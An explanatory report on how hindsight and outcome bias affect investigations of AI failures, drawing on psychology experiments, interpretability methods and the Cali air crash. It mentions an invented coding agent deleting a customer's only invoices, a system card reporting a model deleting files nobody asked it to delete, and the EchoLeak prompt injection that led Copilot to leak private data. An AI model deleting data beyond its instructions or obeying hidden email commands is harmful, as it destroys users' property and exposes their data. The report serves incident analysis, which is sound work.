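# Hindsight and outcome bias when reconstructing why an AI model failed

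## What are hindsight bias and outcome bias, and how is an AI failure reconstructed?

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to see it as having been more likely or more foreseeable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, beyond what the result reveals about the decision's quality. Psychologists have found hindsight bias in doctors, auditors and jurors, among others, and Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, put the number of scholarly papers on it at more than 800. People who investigate AI failures can easily fall into both biases because they start after something has gone wrong. Hardly anyone has tested these investigators directly, so the concern about them rests mostly on studies of other professions.

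An invented incident will help to keep the two apart. A software company runs a coding agent, meaning a language model that can execute commands on a computer as well as write text. An engineer asks it to free up space on a customer's server. The agent lists the folders, finds one named "archive_old" that no program has opened for a year, writes that the contents look like leftovers, and deletes it. The folder held the customer's only copies of seven years of invoices. (For a real case of mass deletion there is SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*; a junction is a link that makes one folder stand in for another.)

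The next morning a colleague reads the log and says the deletion was bound to happen. If the colleague would have called it unlikely the day before, on the same facts, this is hindsight bias, a misjudgment of how probable an event was. A manager then says that letting the agent run was a bad decision, only because the files are gone. This is outcome bias, a misjudgment of how good a decision was. A person can make either mistake without the other. For example, the manager might accept that the risk was one in five hundred and still mark the engineer down for taking it. Confirmation bias is the separate tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what one already believes, and it can occur before any outcome is known.

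A judgment shows hindsight or outcome bias only if it relies on knowing the outcome and the facts available beforehand would not support it. The deletion may really have been very likely. The engineer may have given the agent permission to delete anything on a server that had no backup, which was a poor choice when she made it and would have been one even if every invoice had survived.

### Three forms of hindsight bias

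Roese and Vohs distinguish three things that people tend to group together as hindsight bias. One is memory distortion, which they summarize as "I said it would happen". Suppose the engineer wrote down before the run that the agent had a one-in-fifty chance of deleting something it shouldn't. A week later, she remembers writing one in ten. She can discover the error only by checking her original note, and in most companies nobody writes such a note.

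Inevitability ("It had to happen") is a belief about the world. The colleague who holds it thinks that with that folder name, that instruction and those permissions, no other outcome was possible. Foreseeability ("I knew it would happen") is a belief about oneself, and the colleague who holds it is now sure they could have seen the loss coming. Someone can believe the loss was inevitable without believing they could have foreseen it, for instance if they blame a hidden bug that made it certain but that nobody could have spotted. Roese and Vohs therefore arrange the three in levels, with memory distortion at the bottom and foreseeability at the top, and suggest that the broader beliefs lead to the narrower ones. They acknowledge that the evidence for this arrangement was sparse when they wrote.

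People can still use what they learn from a failure. Roese and Vohs distinguish between applying new knowledge to present decisions and using it to judge past ones. In their example, a tumour is unmistakable on a recent X-ray. The current doctor should use that image to plan treatment, but it isn't a fair measure of what an earlier doctor should have seen on an earlier image that looked normal. Likewise, the company in the invented case should switch on backups today, but it would be wrong to assume that the engineer knew on Monday what the company now knows about the invoices.

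### When a bad result is fair evidence

It is harder to say what counts as outcome bias, because results sometimes do reveal something about decisions. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, address this by separating facts that only the decision maker knew at the time, facts that only the judge knows afterwards (including the outcome), and facts that both know. If the judge knows everything relevant that the decision maker knew, the outcome should not affect the judge's evaluation, and any effect it does have is bias.

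Outside the laboratory, the person judging a decision seldom has all the relevant information. The manager may not know whether the engineer saw a warning and clicked past it, and the loss of the files makes it somewhat more likely that the engineer did. In such cases, a bad result is legitimate but weak evidence of a bad decision. People can also legitimately learn from the results of a series of similar decisions. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck of unknown composition, where each card drawn provides some information about the rest. If the company has the same agent working on two hundred servers, one deletion is a reason to revise the estimated risk on the other 199.

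A complete log leaves less room for these excuses. Once the manager can read the prompt, permissions and backup settings that the engineer had in front of her, the manager can learn little more about her choice from the loss of the invoices. Investigators also judge the agent's own step, and the same test applies. Deleting a folder that nobody had opened for a year may or may not have been reasonable given the instruction, and what the folder turned out to contain does not settle the question.

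The two biases can also compound. According to Baron and Hershey, an outcome can affect the verdict on a decision both by raising the probability that the judge assigns to what happened and by influencing the verdict directly. A manager with both biases thinks the risk was larger than it was and then penalises the engineer more than even that inflated risk would justify.

### From the transcript to a causal account

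Reconstructing an AI failure means working back from it to an account of what caused it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent. Outsiders can rarely reconstruct a failure fully. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, judges that reading a model's internals after an incident is unlikely to be practical soon, partly because it requires extensive access that developers have commercial and security reasons to refuse, and partly because researchers disagree about how reliable the tools are. The fullest reconstructions therefore come from the developers. Whoever does the work knows the outcome throughout, but that knowledge can influence some steps more than others.

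Reconstructing an AI failure starts with records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what an investigator needs: the full transcript of inputs, tool results and outputs, the exact model version and its settings, and the state of the tools before, during and after the run. They recommend that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it where an investigation calls for more. This is sensible given cost and privacy, but knowledge of the outcome can then shape which evidence survives, because logs of the failed run may be kept while those of uneventful runs on similar servers expire. The investigator could have used those uneventful runs as control runs, meaning comparable runs that did not end in failure and are examined in the same way.

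Next the investigator reads the agent's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought. Ezell and colleagues sort an agent's possible errors into observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. In the invented case, the agent may never have opened a note explaining what the folder held, may have misread the note, may have read it correctly and deleted the folder anyway, or may have meant to delete a subfolder and typed the wrong path. They offer these categories as a source of hypotheses and do not mean to suggest that the agent has a human-like mind. Knowing the outcome strongly affects how the investigator reads the reasoning, because "the contents look like leftovers" is an unremarkable line in a cleaning job until the reader has heard about the invoices. Written reasoning also does not always match the computation that led to the action.

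That is one reason to examine the model's internal computations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer of its network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. An ordinary log saves the text but not the activations, so the investigator runs the saved transcript through the same version of the model again and records them. The investigator also has to choose which layer and which tokens to examine. The tokens just before the delete command are an obvious choice only to someone who already knows that the command follows.

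Raw activations mean nothing to a human reader, and researchers have two main ways of making them legible. One is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to break each activation into a few parts drawn from a very large learned stock. Roughly,

activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a fixed direction in the space of activations, each f is the strength with which that direction is present, and nearly all the f's are zero at any one token. Each direction is a feature; some papers call it a latent. Training supplies no names for features. People, or another model, look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name it after what those texts seem to share. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), for example, researchers at the company called one feature "misaligned persona" because it responded most to quotations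 from morally questionable characters. A name like that is an interpretation, and a different reader with a different failure in mind might have chosen another.

The other way is the activation verbalizer, which turns an activation into a description in ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts this method with sparse autoencoders, whose components are labeled later by inspection, whereas here the code is replaced by English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two networks together. The verbalizer writes a description, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the original activation from the description alone, with closer matches scoring better.

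A description can score well without being true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the text readable by first training both networks on summaries of ordinary passages and by penalising drift during later training, but false details still get in. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the AI company's plain-language account of the method, warns that a verbalizer may invent things that are not in the transcript. An investigator can catch those by checking the transcript, but invented claims about the model's internal reasoning are much harder to catch, so the company's researchers read for recurring themes and look for independent confirmation. That is reasonable advice, although an investigator who knows about the invoices may notice a theme of recklessness more easily than a theme of tidying up.

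Some related tools let knowledge of the outcome into the analysis more directly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) places activation oracles in the same family; researchers train these to answer any question about an activation. An investigator could ask "What is this passage about?" or "Does the model recognise that these files matter?", but it is hard to imagine anyone asking the second question before the files were lost.

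Picking out features is the next step, and there are a great many to pick from. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, typically work with about two million. They narrow the field by attribution, an estimate of how much a feature contributed to a particular output, such as the delete command. The direct method would be to set one feature back to its average level, run the model again and see whether the command becomes less probable. Doing that for every feature costs too much, so they approximate the answer from a slope and a distance:

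δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation, ā is its average over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The gradient g is the rate at which the model's loss changes with the activation, and the loss is low when the output is probable. A large positive δ suggests that the feature made the output more probable. The approximation holds only if the gradient stays roughly constant between ā and a. Attribution also needs an output to explain, and an investigator who already knows what happened chooses the deletion as that output and ranks the features by their estimated effect on it.

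Because attribution is an estimate, Dupre la Tour and Mossing use steering as a separate check. Steering means adding a feature's direction to the activations, or removing it, while the model runs to see whether the behaviour changes. It is one kind of counterfactual test, in which the investigator reruns the model with one thing changed. Another kind changes one part of the prompt, for example by renaming "archive_old" to "invoices" or adding an instruction to ask before deleting.

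Anthropic followed this procedure in the system card (the technical report accompanying a release) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Its staff collected real transcripts in which the model had taken destructive actions, including deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. They cut each transcript just before the destructive action, let the model continue from there, and measured how adding and subtracting candidate directions changed the rate of such actions.

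An investigator uses knowledge of the ending to decide where to make the cut, and may also use it to choose candidates. The result of a new run doesn't depend on that knowledge. If the investigator writes down before the run that removing a feature will make deletions rarer, that is a prospective prediction, which nobody yet knows the answer to and which could turn out to be wrong. Everything earlier was retrospective reading, in which someone who already knew the outcome interpreted transcripts or activations.

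The final step is to write the account. Ezell and colleagues want it to cover a chain of causes, from the design of the system, through the circumstances of the run, to the error itself. A real vulnerability they discuss, EchoLeak, shows that the cause can remain unclear even when the outcome is known. An email containing hidden instructions could lead Microsoft 365 Copilot to reveal private data. From the public record, they could not determine whether the system had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These are different faults, but either would give a coherent explanation of the same outcome. Roese and Vohs attribute the feeling that an event had to happen largely to how coherent its explanation is, so the coherent account that the company has asked the investigator for may make the failure seem inevitable.

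## How strongly does knowing the outcome change judgment?

Researchers measure how an outcome affects judgment by giving several groups the same account of events with different endings, then comparing how the groups judge the earlier events. The typical shift is moderate, around ten percentage points on an estimated probability or one point on a ten-point scale. It is sometimes much larger. For example, telling doctors that a patient was harmed can nearly halve the share who call the care adequate.

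### One account, several endings

A medical journal reprinted the founding 1975 paper as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. In the first experiment, students read a passage of about 150 words on a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups each read an extra sentence reporting a different outcome: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. Most of these readers received a false ending. All the students then estimated how probable each of the four outcomes had been, given the passage.

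Fischhoff did the same with a near-riot in Atlanta and two clinical cases. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average and 23.4 at most. This roughly doubled the odds, so a reader who would have given an outcome a 25% chance would give it about 40% after being told it happened. Only 2.1% of the readers who were told an outcome called it 100% probable.

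For anyone who reads transcripts, the more important result is that knowing the outcome changed which statements stood out, rather than making the whole passage look more significant. Fischhoff divided the text into short statements and asked readers how much each had mattered to the outcome. Readers who believed that the British had won thought it highly relevant that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, while readers who believed that the Gurkhas had won thought this rather irrelevant. The governor-general's decision to deal with the Gurkhas once and for all seemed relevant whatever the ending. People who read the same passage therefore came away with different evidence. An agent's log can run to hundreds of lines, which leaves far more room for this effect than a 150-word passage.

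The readers were mostly unaware of the change. When Fischhoff gave 80 students an ending and told them to answer as they would have without it, their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points above those of readers who had not known the ending. The ending also changed their relevance ratings. In another experiment, students who knew an ending had to guess what uninformed students elsewhere had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. An investigator does something similar when asking what an engineer should have seen at the time. Knowing the outcome also distorts people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had people estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. When recalling their estimates weeks or months later, the same people overstated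 the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

Arkes and colleagues used the design with 75 physicians in 1981. The physicians read about a 37-year-old bartender with a hot, swollen knee and, a few days later, similar symptoms in a wrist and the other knee. One group, told no diagnosis, assigned probabilities to four possible diagnoses. The other four groups did the same, but their history opened by stating one of the four as the diagnosis. The bias appeared in only two of these groups, those told post-streptococcal arthritis or hepatitis. The uninformed group had considered these the least probable diagnoses, and physicians told one of them were two to three times as likely as the uninformed group to favour it. Physicians told Reiter's syndrome or gout, which the uninformed group put at 44% and 29%, showed no such shift.

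Fischhoff had also found that the less likely an outcome seemed beforehand, the more a report of it changed people's estimates. A coding agent that works without trouble on most days and then deletes a customer's records has produced an unlikely outcome, so the bias may be large in AI incidents. This is still an inference from studies of judgments about wars and swollen knees.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of d = 0.60, or a difference of 0.6 standard deviations between the averages compared. The atlas records the other two, by Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025), as failures. Both also measured depressive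 symptoms, and Pinto found no significant difference between retrospective and prospective judgments. A null result can come from a small sample as easily as from a missing effect. The bias also appears among working doctors judging cases in their own field, so the two failures give more reason to doubt that the effect has one fixed size than to doubt that it exists.

### One decision, good and bad results

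In Fischhoff's experiments, knowing the outcome changed how probable people thought an event had been. To test whether the outcome also directly affects how people judge a decision, Baron and Hershey told participants the probabilities. In their first experiment, 20 students read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the decision scored 0.85 on average in the version where the man recovered and −0.05 in the version where he died.

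Across all the matched cases the gap was 0.70. Students saw both versions of each case, well separated in a list of 15, which may have narrowed the gap. Many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, and 46% of the pairs received equal ratings. Where the ratings differed, the successful version was rated higher nearly five times as often as the unsuccessful one. In interviews afterwards, seven of eight students said that results should not count, but results had still influenced the ratings of these seven as a group. Four of the eight said they had ignored the results, but the ratings of all four showed the bias.

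In medical cases, readers may suspect that the doctor knew more than they do. Baron and Hershey therefore repeated the exercise with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there is nothing more to know. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, readers rated his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Their ratings also depended on the outcome of the option he passed up. When he took the $200, they rated his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Investigators of AI failures can produce similar evidence about the option not taken at will, by rerunning the model with a safer instruction. If the model then deletes nothing, they can hold the avoidable loss against the person who wrote the original instruction, though the rerun doesn't show what that person knew.

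The first experiment tested only twenty students, but a much larger study found the bias in the same direction. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a preregistered repetition with 692 people, in which different people judged the good and bad results.

### Reviewers with professional experience

Professionals reviewing an incident are in a very different position from students rating a stranger's gamble. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 191 Dutch doctors, most of them emergency physicians, judged four cases chosen to range from excellent to poor care. The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to learn that the patient had done well, that the patient had done badly, or nothing about the outcome. The doctors rated the care and estimated how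 likely a bad outcome had been.

In a headache case with excellent care, the ending made no difference to either answer. In the other three it changed both:

| Case and intended quality of care | Outcome stated | Doctors who called the care adequate | Average estimated chance of a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good | Bad | 44% | 32.4% |
| | None | 84% | 14.9% |
| | Good | 88% | 20.0% |
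| Trauma, below average | Bad | 9% | 43.5% |
| | None | 31% | 32.1% |
| | Good | 43% | 31.5% |
| Chest pain, poor | Bad | 5% | 62.2% |
| | None | 8% | 49.2% |
| | Good | 24% | 38.2% |

The doctors who learned no outcome provide a baseline for measuring the effect of each ending. In the abdominal pain case, learning of a bad outcome lowered approval of the care from 84% to 44%, while learning of a good one hardly raised it. In the chest pain case, the good outcome had the larger effect, raising approval from 8% to 24%, which suggests that a lucky result can make poor care seem more acceptable. An investigator who compares a failed AI run with uneventful control runs may likewise excuse carelessness in the control runs that they would condemn in the failed one.

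The headache case doesn't fit well with the idea that unlikely outcomes move judgment most. The bad outcome was rare, yet it did not change the doctors' judgments. Plaum and colleagues suggest this is because the doctors recognised it as rare whatever they had read. Perhaps people resist the bias when they can see clearly that the care was excellent and the patient unlucky. Few investigators of a language model can judge its behaviour that clearly, because they have no agreed standard for excellent behaviour at each step.

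Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, tested 62 doctors who supervise trainees. In one of the six cases, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The two versions of the case differ only in the last paragraph, where the patient either recovers on antibiotics or gets worse because there was a clot. Supervisors gave an average mark of 5.25 out of 10 after bad outcomes and 6.26 after good ones. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so the average mark for the same reasoning was a pass only when the outcome was good. The supervisors' scores did not change when they wrote out their feedback and then marked the trainee again.

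In their written comments, the supervisors made 31% more negative points after a bad outcome and about as many positive ones. Of all their points, 97% concerned the trainee's process and hardly any mentioned the result, so a trainee reading them could not have known that the outcome had prompted some of them. Similarly, an incident report that discusses only flaws in an agent's reasoning may be more influenced by the outcome than it appears. Van Sassen and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Zwaan and colleagues, in which physicians found twice as many errors in the reasoning behind an ambiguous case when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong.

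Limited evidence suggests that reviewers change what they attend to when they learn the outcome partway through. In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), small groups of doctors discussed a psychiatric patient's risk and were told the ending halfway through. Doctors who learned that the patient had killed someone went back to passages about danger to others that they had earlier given less attention, but they did not change the treatment plan they favoured. The results are preliminary and come from only ten people, but they match what Fischhoff found when he asked which facts were relevant.

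*Investigators are human too* (Lea, Budworth and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing actual investigation. Its 212 participants were 100 members of the public, 71 healthcare staff and 41 experts in patient safety or incident investigation. Each read about three hospital incidents, with the findings of an investigation, and the researchers varied only how badly the patient fared. On a five-point scale, ratings of staff responsibility rose from 2.99 with little or no harm to 3.16 with severe harm and 3.25 with death. When choosing recommendations from a list, participants picked punitive ones 42 times after little or no harm, 45 times after severe harm and 67 times after a death, out of roughly 800 choices at each level of harm. A combined score for how far the recommendations targeted individuals moved in the same direction but fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

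Ratings of how avoidable the incident had been stayed at about 4 out of 5 whatever the harm. These steady ratings don't rule out hindsight bias, because everyone in the study knew that an incident had occurred and there was no uninformed group for comparison. Lea and colleagues suggest that hindsight bias may explain why the ratings were so high. The largest shift was in how important participants thought it was to investigate, which rose from 4.09 to 4.73. If AI companies behave similarly, they will study the runs that did damage and learn little about the near misses.

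Lea and colleagues conclude that expertise reduces outcome bias without removing it. Their figures show that experts were more lenient overall, but not clearly that the outcome affected them less. Experts held staff less responsible, with ratings of 2.82 for those with a clinical background and 2.66 for the rest, against 3.67 among the public. But the share of experts who chose a punitive recommendation rose from 14.6% after little or no harm to 24.4% after a death. The public's share rose by a similar amount, from 25% to 34%. The comparison is rough because there were only 41 experts, so their increase is the difference between six people and ten. The evidence on hindsight bias is no clearer. According to Roese and Vohs, a 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to a smaller bias, but a larger 2004 meta-analysis, which defined expertise more strictly, found no relation. This evidence is too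 weak to justify relying on an AI investigator's experience as protection against either bias.

### Why the ending changes the reading

Fischhoff thought that people immediately and effortlessly absorb an outcome into what they already know, and cannot remove it afterwards. Roese and Vohs call this knowledge updating, in which new information strengthens the memories that fit it and leaves those that don't in the background. In one experiment they describe, people read about a romantic encounter, and some learned that it ended in rape. A week later, these readers misremembered details in ways that fitted the ending. A complete log gives an investigator some protection, because anyone can look up what the agent wrote, but it helps less with details the investigator no longer thinks worth looking up.

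Sense-making is the slower process of building a causal story, and the better the story, the greater the bias. A surprising outcome increases hindsight bias only if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise. An AI failure that baffles a team at first could therefore seem inevitable a few days later, once somebody has found a feature that appears to explain it. Roese and Vohs also draw on an argument by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. People looking ahead can accept that many causes might lead to many results, but when they look back, they trace the one result that occurred to one or a few causes and overlook the role of chance.

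People also feel more certain about an explanation when it comes to mind easily. Those asked to think of two explanations for an event show more hindsight bias than those asked for ten, apparently because struggling to find ten makes the event seem harder to explain. A language model can produce a fluent explanation of a failure in seconds. The same mechanism gives some reason to expect that reading one would increase hindsight bias, but this is an open question.

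Motives such as wanting the world to be predictable or wanting to look good can strengthen or weaken hindsight bias. People who felt in control of a situation that went wrong tend to say that nobody could have seen it coming, which deflects blame, while bystanders tend to say that they knew all along, which makes their judgment look good. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost the Israeli election of 1999, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents. By the same logic, a company that trained a failed model would be inclined to call the failure unforeseeable and its critics would be inclined to call it obvious, so neither side's confidence would be good evidence of whether the failure was foreseeable.

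These mechanisms explain why an event comes to look more probable, but they don't fully explain why people condemn a decision when they already know the probabilities. Quinn, Pezzo and colleagues (2018), in *Does Hindsight Bias Mediate Outcome Bias?*, asked 121 people about a social worker who had not reported a child with a broken arm. People rated the decision differently depending on whether the parents turned out to be abusive, but changes in how likely abuse had seemed did not account for the difference. Baron and Hershey suspected that a bad result draws attention to the arguments against a decision. They found this when a physician had chosen the operation but not when the patient had, so it can be only part of the explanation. They also proposed that people overextend a usually useful rule that bad results are a sign of bad decisions.

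### How far a result counts as evidence

Judging decisions by their results has a reasonable defence. If careless decisions lead to more losses than careful ones, a loss is some reason to suspect carelessness. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, used this defence to criticise other researchers. According to Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, they argued that studies of people who judge decisions by results had not established that doing so is a bias. Lipshitz replied that the defence is a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of concluding that someone was careless because carelessness leads to losses and there has been a loss. He added that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without deciding whether they are right to.

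Some invented numbers show how much truth there is on each side. Suppose that one engineer in five skips the backup check before letting an agent clean up a server. When the engineer skips it, 5% of runs lose something valuable, and when the engineer makes it, 1% do. In 1,000 runs, the 200 that follow a skipped check will produce 10 losses, and the 800 that follow a proper check will produce 8. Of the 18 losses, 10 follow a skipped check, or 56%. A manager who knows only that files are gone should therefore raise the suspicion of a skipped check from 20% to 56%, which is a big change and a justified one. The general rule is

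odds after the loss = odds before × (chance of a loss if careless ÷ chance of a loss if careful)

and here it gives ¼ × 5 = 1¼, or five to four.

By the same rule, a manager who is 90% sure that the engineer skipped the check is too confident. That would require losses to be 36 times as common after a skipped check as after a completed one, and they are only five times as common. The justified level of suspicion also depends on how often engineers skip the check. In a company where one in a hundred does, the same loss justifies a suspicion of only about 5%. Lipshitz's warning applies there, because most losses in that company follow careful decisions even though carelessness makes a loss more likely. If a log shows that the engineer made the check, the manager knows it wasn't skipped, whatever was lost.

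In this example, good results are much weaker evidence than bad ones about whether the engineer was careful. Of the 982 runs that end without a loss, 190 (19%) follow a skipped check. Seeing a run end without a loss therefore lowers the manager's suspicion of a skipped check only from 20% to 19%.

The severity of a loss may provide no evidence of carelessness. For example, how careful an engineer was has nothing to do with whether a forgotten folder held invoices or duplicates of old photographs, so the ratio in the formula is 1 and the odds should not change. In the hospital incidents that Lea and colleagues designed, the events were identical and only chance determined how badly the patient was hurt. Participants could reasonably have blamed the staff more after a death only if they believed the description had left something out.

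In Baron and Hershey's last experiment, outcome bias would push judgments in the opposite direction from what the outcome legitimately showed. They asked 111 students to imagine a classmate drawing cards for both of them, with each winning $20 for a red card. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and a "mystery" deck had an unknown mixture. In two of the conditions, the classmate drew from the mystery deck first, then switched to the ordinary one. If every mixture is equally likely at the start, a red card from the mystery deck raises the chance of another red to two in three, and a black card lowers it to one in three. Switching after a win therefore meant giving up the better bet, while switching after a loss was sensible.

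The students preferred classmates who had won. Of the 29 whose classmate won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 whose classmate lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Sensible learning from the results would have led the students to prefer classmates who had lost, so it cannot explain their preference.

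Hindsight bias needs a similar test, because raising a probability after learning the outcome is not always a mistake. Fischhoff imagines someone who has seen four wars exactly like the British–Gurkha one, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the Gurkhas win a fifth, that person should raise their estimate for the next such war, from 50% to 60% on a simple count. The average shift Fischhoff measured was about this large, so its size alone cannot show that his readers were wrong. Better evidence comes from the readers who were told to answer as if they did not know the outcome. They should have ignored it, but their estimates were still 9.2 points too high.

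### Language models as reviewers

Developers can use another language model to read transcripts, but that model may have learned the same biases from human writing. No study found for this report tests this directly by giving a model the same incident with different outcomes and comparing its judgments. A researcher could easily do so with the log of the invented clean-up job, ending one copy with the loss of seven years of invoices and another with the recovery of some disk space. The researcher could then ask the model how reasonable the deletion was, how likely a loss had been, and which lines of the log mattered most.

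Testing a model for outcome bias would be cleaner in one respect than testing people, because a model can judge each version of a case in a separate session with no record of the other. Baron and Hershey's students often remembered what they had said about the other version. Until someone has run this test, replacing a human reviewer with a model that also knows the outcome is no substitute for withholding the outcome.

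## What has accident investigation learned about working backwards from a known outcome?

Accident investigators can seldom avoid knowing the outcome, because it is the reason they were called in. Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, argues that an investigator who starts from the crash tends to list what people failed to do without explaining what they actually did. Dekker, a human factors researcher, draws on published accident reports rather than experiments, and several of his examples come from one crash. He can therefore show what the mistakes look like, but not how often investigators make them.

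### The crash near Cali

On the night of 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965 was descending towards Cali, Colombia, along a valley between high mountains. The Boeing 757 had left Miami about two hours late. The official account is the *Cali Accident Report* (1996) by Aeronautica Civil, Colombia's aviation authority.

The pilots had planned to land from the south. The wind was calm, so the controller offered them runway 19, which they could approach directly from the north. They accepted after a four-second exchange. They now had to descend faster, find and read a different chart, and set up a new approach in the flight computer.

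The new approach began at a radio beacon called Tulua and led to another, Rozo, near the runway. The captain had already set the computer to fly direct to Cali, which erased Tulua from the display. One of the pilots then entered "R", the letter printed beside Rozo on the chart. In the computer's database, R meant Romeo, a beacon in Bogotá about 130 miles away, and Rozo came up only if a pilot typed its full name. The aircraft turned left and flew east for about a minute, still descending. When the pilots turned back towards the runway, mountains were in the way. A ground warning sounded 13 seconds before the cockpit recording ended. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died.

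### How the ending reshapes the record

Working backwards from the crash makes each earlier moment look like a choice the pilots got wrong. They could have broken off the approach when they couldn't find Tulua, checked the R entry, or refused the new runway. Dekker objects that people at work rarely face such choices, and that what looks like a decision to continue is often just continuing. When the pilots accepted the runway, many outcomes were possible and nothing singled out the crash. Aeronautica Civil thought it likely that both had accepted similar offers before and landed safely.

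Investigators also use the forks to make counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. The crew had left the speedbrakes extended while trying to climb away from the mountain. Speedbrakes are wing panels that help an aircraft descend. An initial study suggested that if the crew had retracted them one second after starting the climb, the aircraft could have been 150 feet above the point where it first hit the trees. Even if that is right, it doesn't explain why the speedbrakes stayed out. Dekker objects that investigators offer such claims in place of an explanation, though he accepts that they can help in finding countermeasures. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used this counterfactual for that purpose when it recommended that new airliners retract their speedbrakes automatically during an emergency climb.

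Investigators can also assemble a pattern from scattered remarks. Aeronautica Civil attributed the pilots' errors partly to hurry, citing the captain's request to "keep the speed up in the descent" and the first officer's comment, more than ten minutes later, that they would "have to scramble to get down". Dekker compares this to taking stones from a quarry to put up a building already planned. Each remark had its own reasons when the pilot made it, but an investigator who has settled on hurry as the theme goes looking for more evidence of it.

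Dekker goes too far in calling the hurry an artifact of the investigator, since the first officer did talk about scrambling. But the remarks are weak evidence that hurry caused the crash unless crews who landed safely made fewer of them. Crews on late flights may well talk like this all the time. To find out, investigators would need recordings of other late flights, which would serve as control runs.

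Finally, investigators judge people's actions against standards that they assemble afterwards. Boeing listed the cockpit indications that would have shown the left turn, including a curved path on the map display and a bank angle of about 16 degrees. Dekker distinguishes data that were physically available from data that somebody busy with several other tasks could have been expected to notice. The speedbrakes (also called spoilers) are a clearer case. Aeronautica Civil acknowledged that the pilots had few cues that the speedbrakes were out and that their airline had no procedure for retracting them in an emergency climb. It still wrote that the crew "should have recognized that the spoilers were still extended". Boeing's training manual told captains to keep a hand on the speedbrake lever, but the airline had not adopted a similar rule.

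The same investigators were more understanding of the controller. The captain had asked him questions that made little sense, and he later said he would have queried them if the pilots had spoken Spanish. Aeronautica Civil considered his limited English, the lack of radar and what he was used to hearing from crews, and concluded that he had not contributed to the crash. It sometimes treated the pilots the same way, calling their choice of the first beacon listed under R a logical assumption and saying the captain could not be expected to realise that Tulua was behind him. Dekker does not quote these passages. However, all four official probable causes are failings of the crew. Aeronautica Civil had issued the rules the controller worked under, so it had some reason to be lenient with him, whether or not this affected its conclusion. AI developers who investigate their own models have a similar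 conflict of interest.

### Why the action made sense at the time

Dekker's remedy starts from the local rationality principle, which goes back to the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. It holds that people do what seems reasonable given their knowledge, goals, and limited time and attention. The investigator therefore asks why an action made sense to people when they took it, instead of where they went wrong. An action can be rational in this sense even if it was mistaken or broke procedure.

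Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, sort what investigators should look for into knowledge, mindset (what a person is attending to) and goals. At Cali, nobody had told the pilots that R meant one beacon on the chart and another in the computer. They were attending to the chart and the missing beacon, not to their descent. They wanted to land safely, but the captain also seems to have wanted to make up time so the cabin crew would get their required rest.

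People also sometimes fail to recall what they have learned when it matters, which Woods and Cook call inert knowledge. In 1992 a Thai Airways crew flew into a mountain near Kathmandu while struggling with their flight computer, unaware that the beacons they wanted were behind them. American Airlines had taught its pilots about this crash, and the two pilots of Flight 965 had probably taken the course. Proof that someone was taught the relevant lesson is therefore not proof that they could use it at the time.

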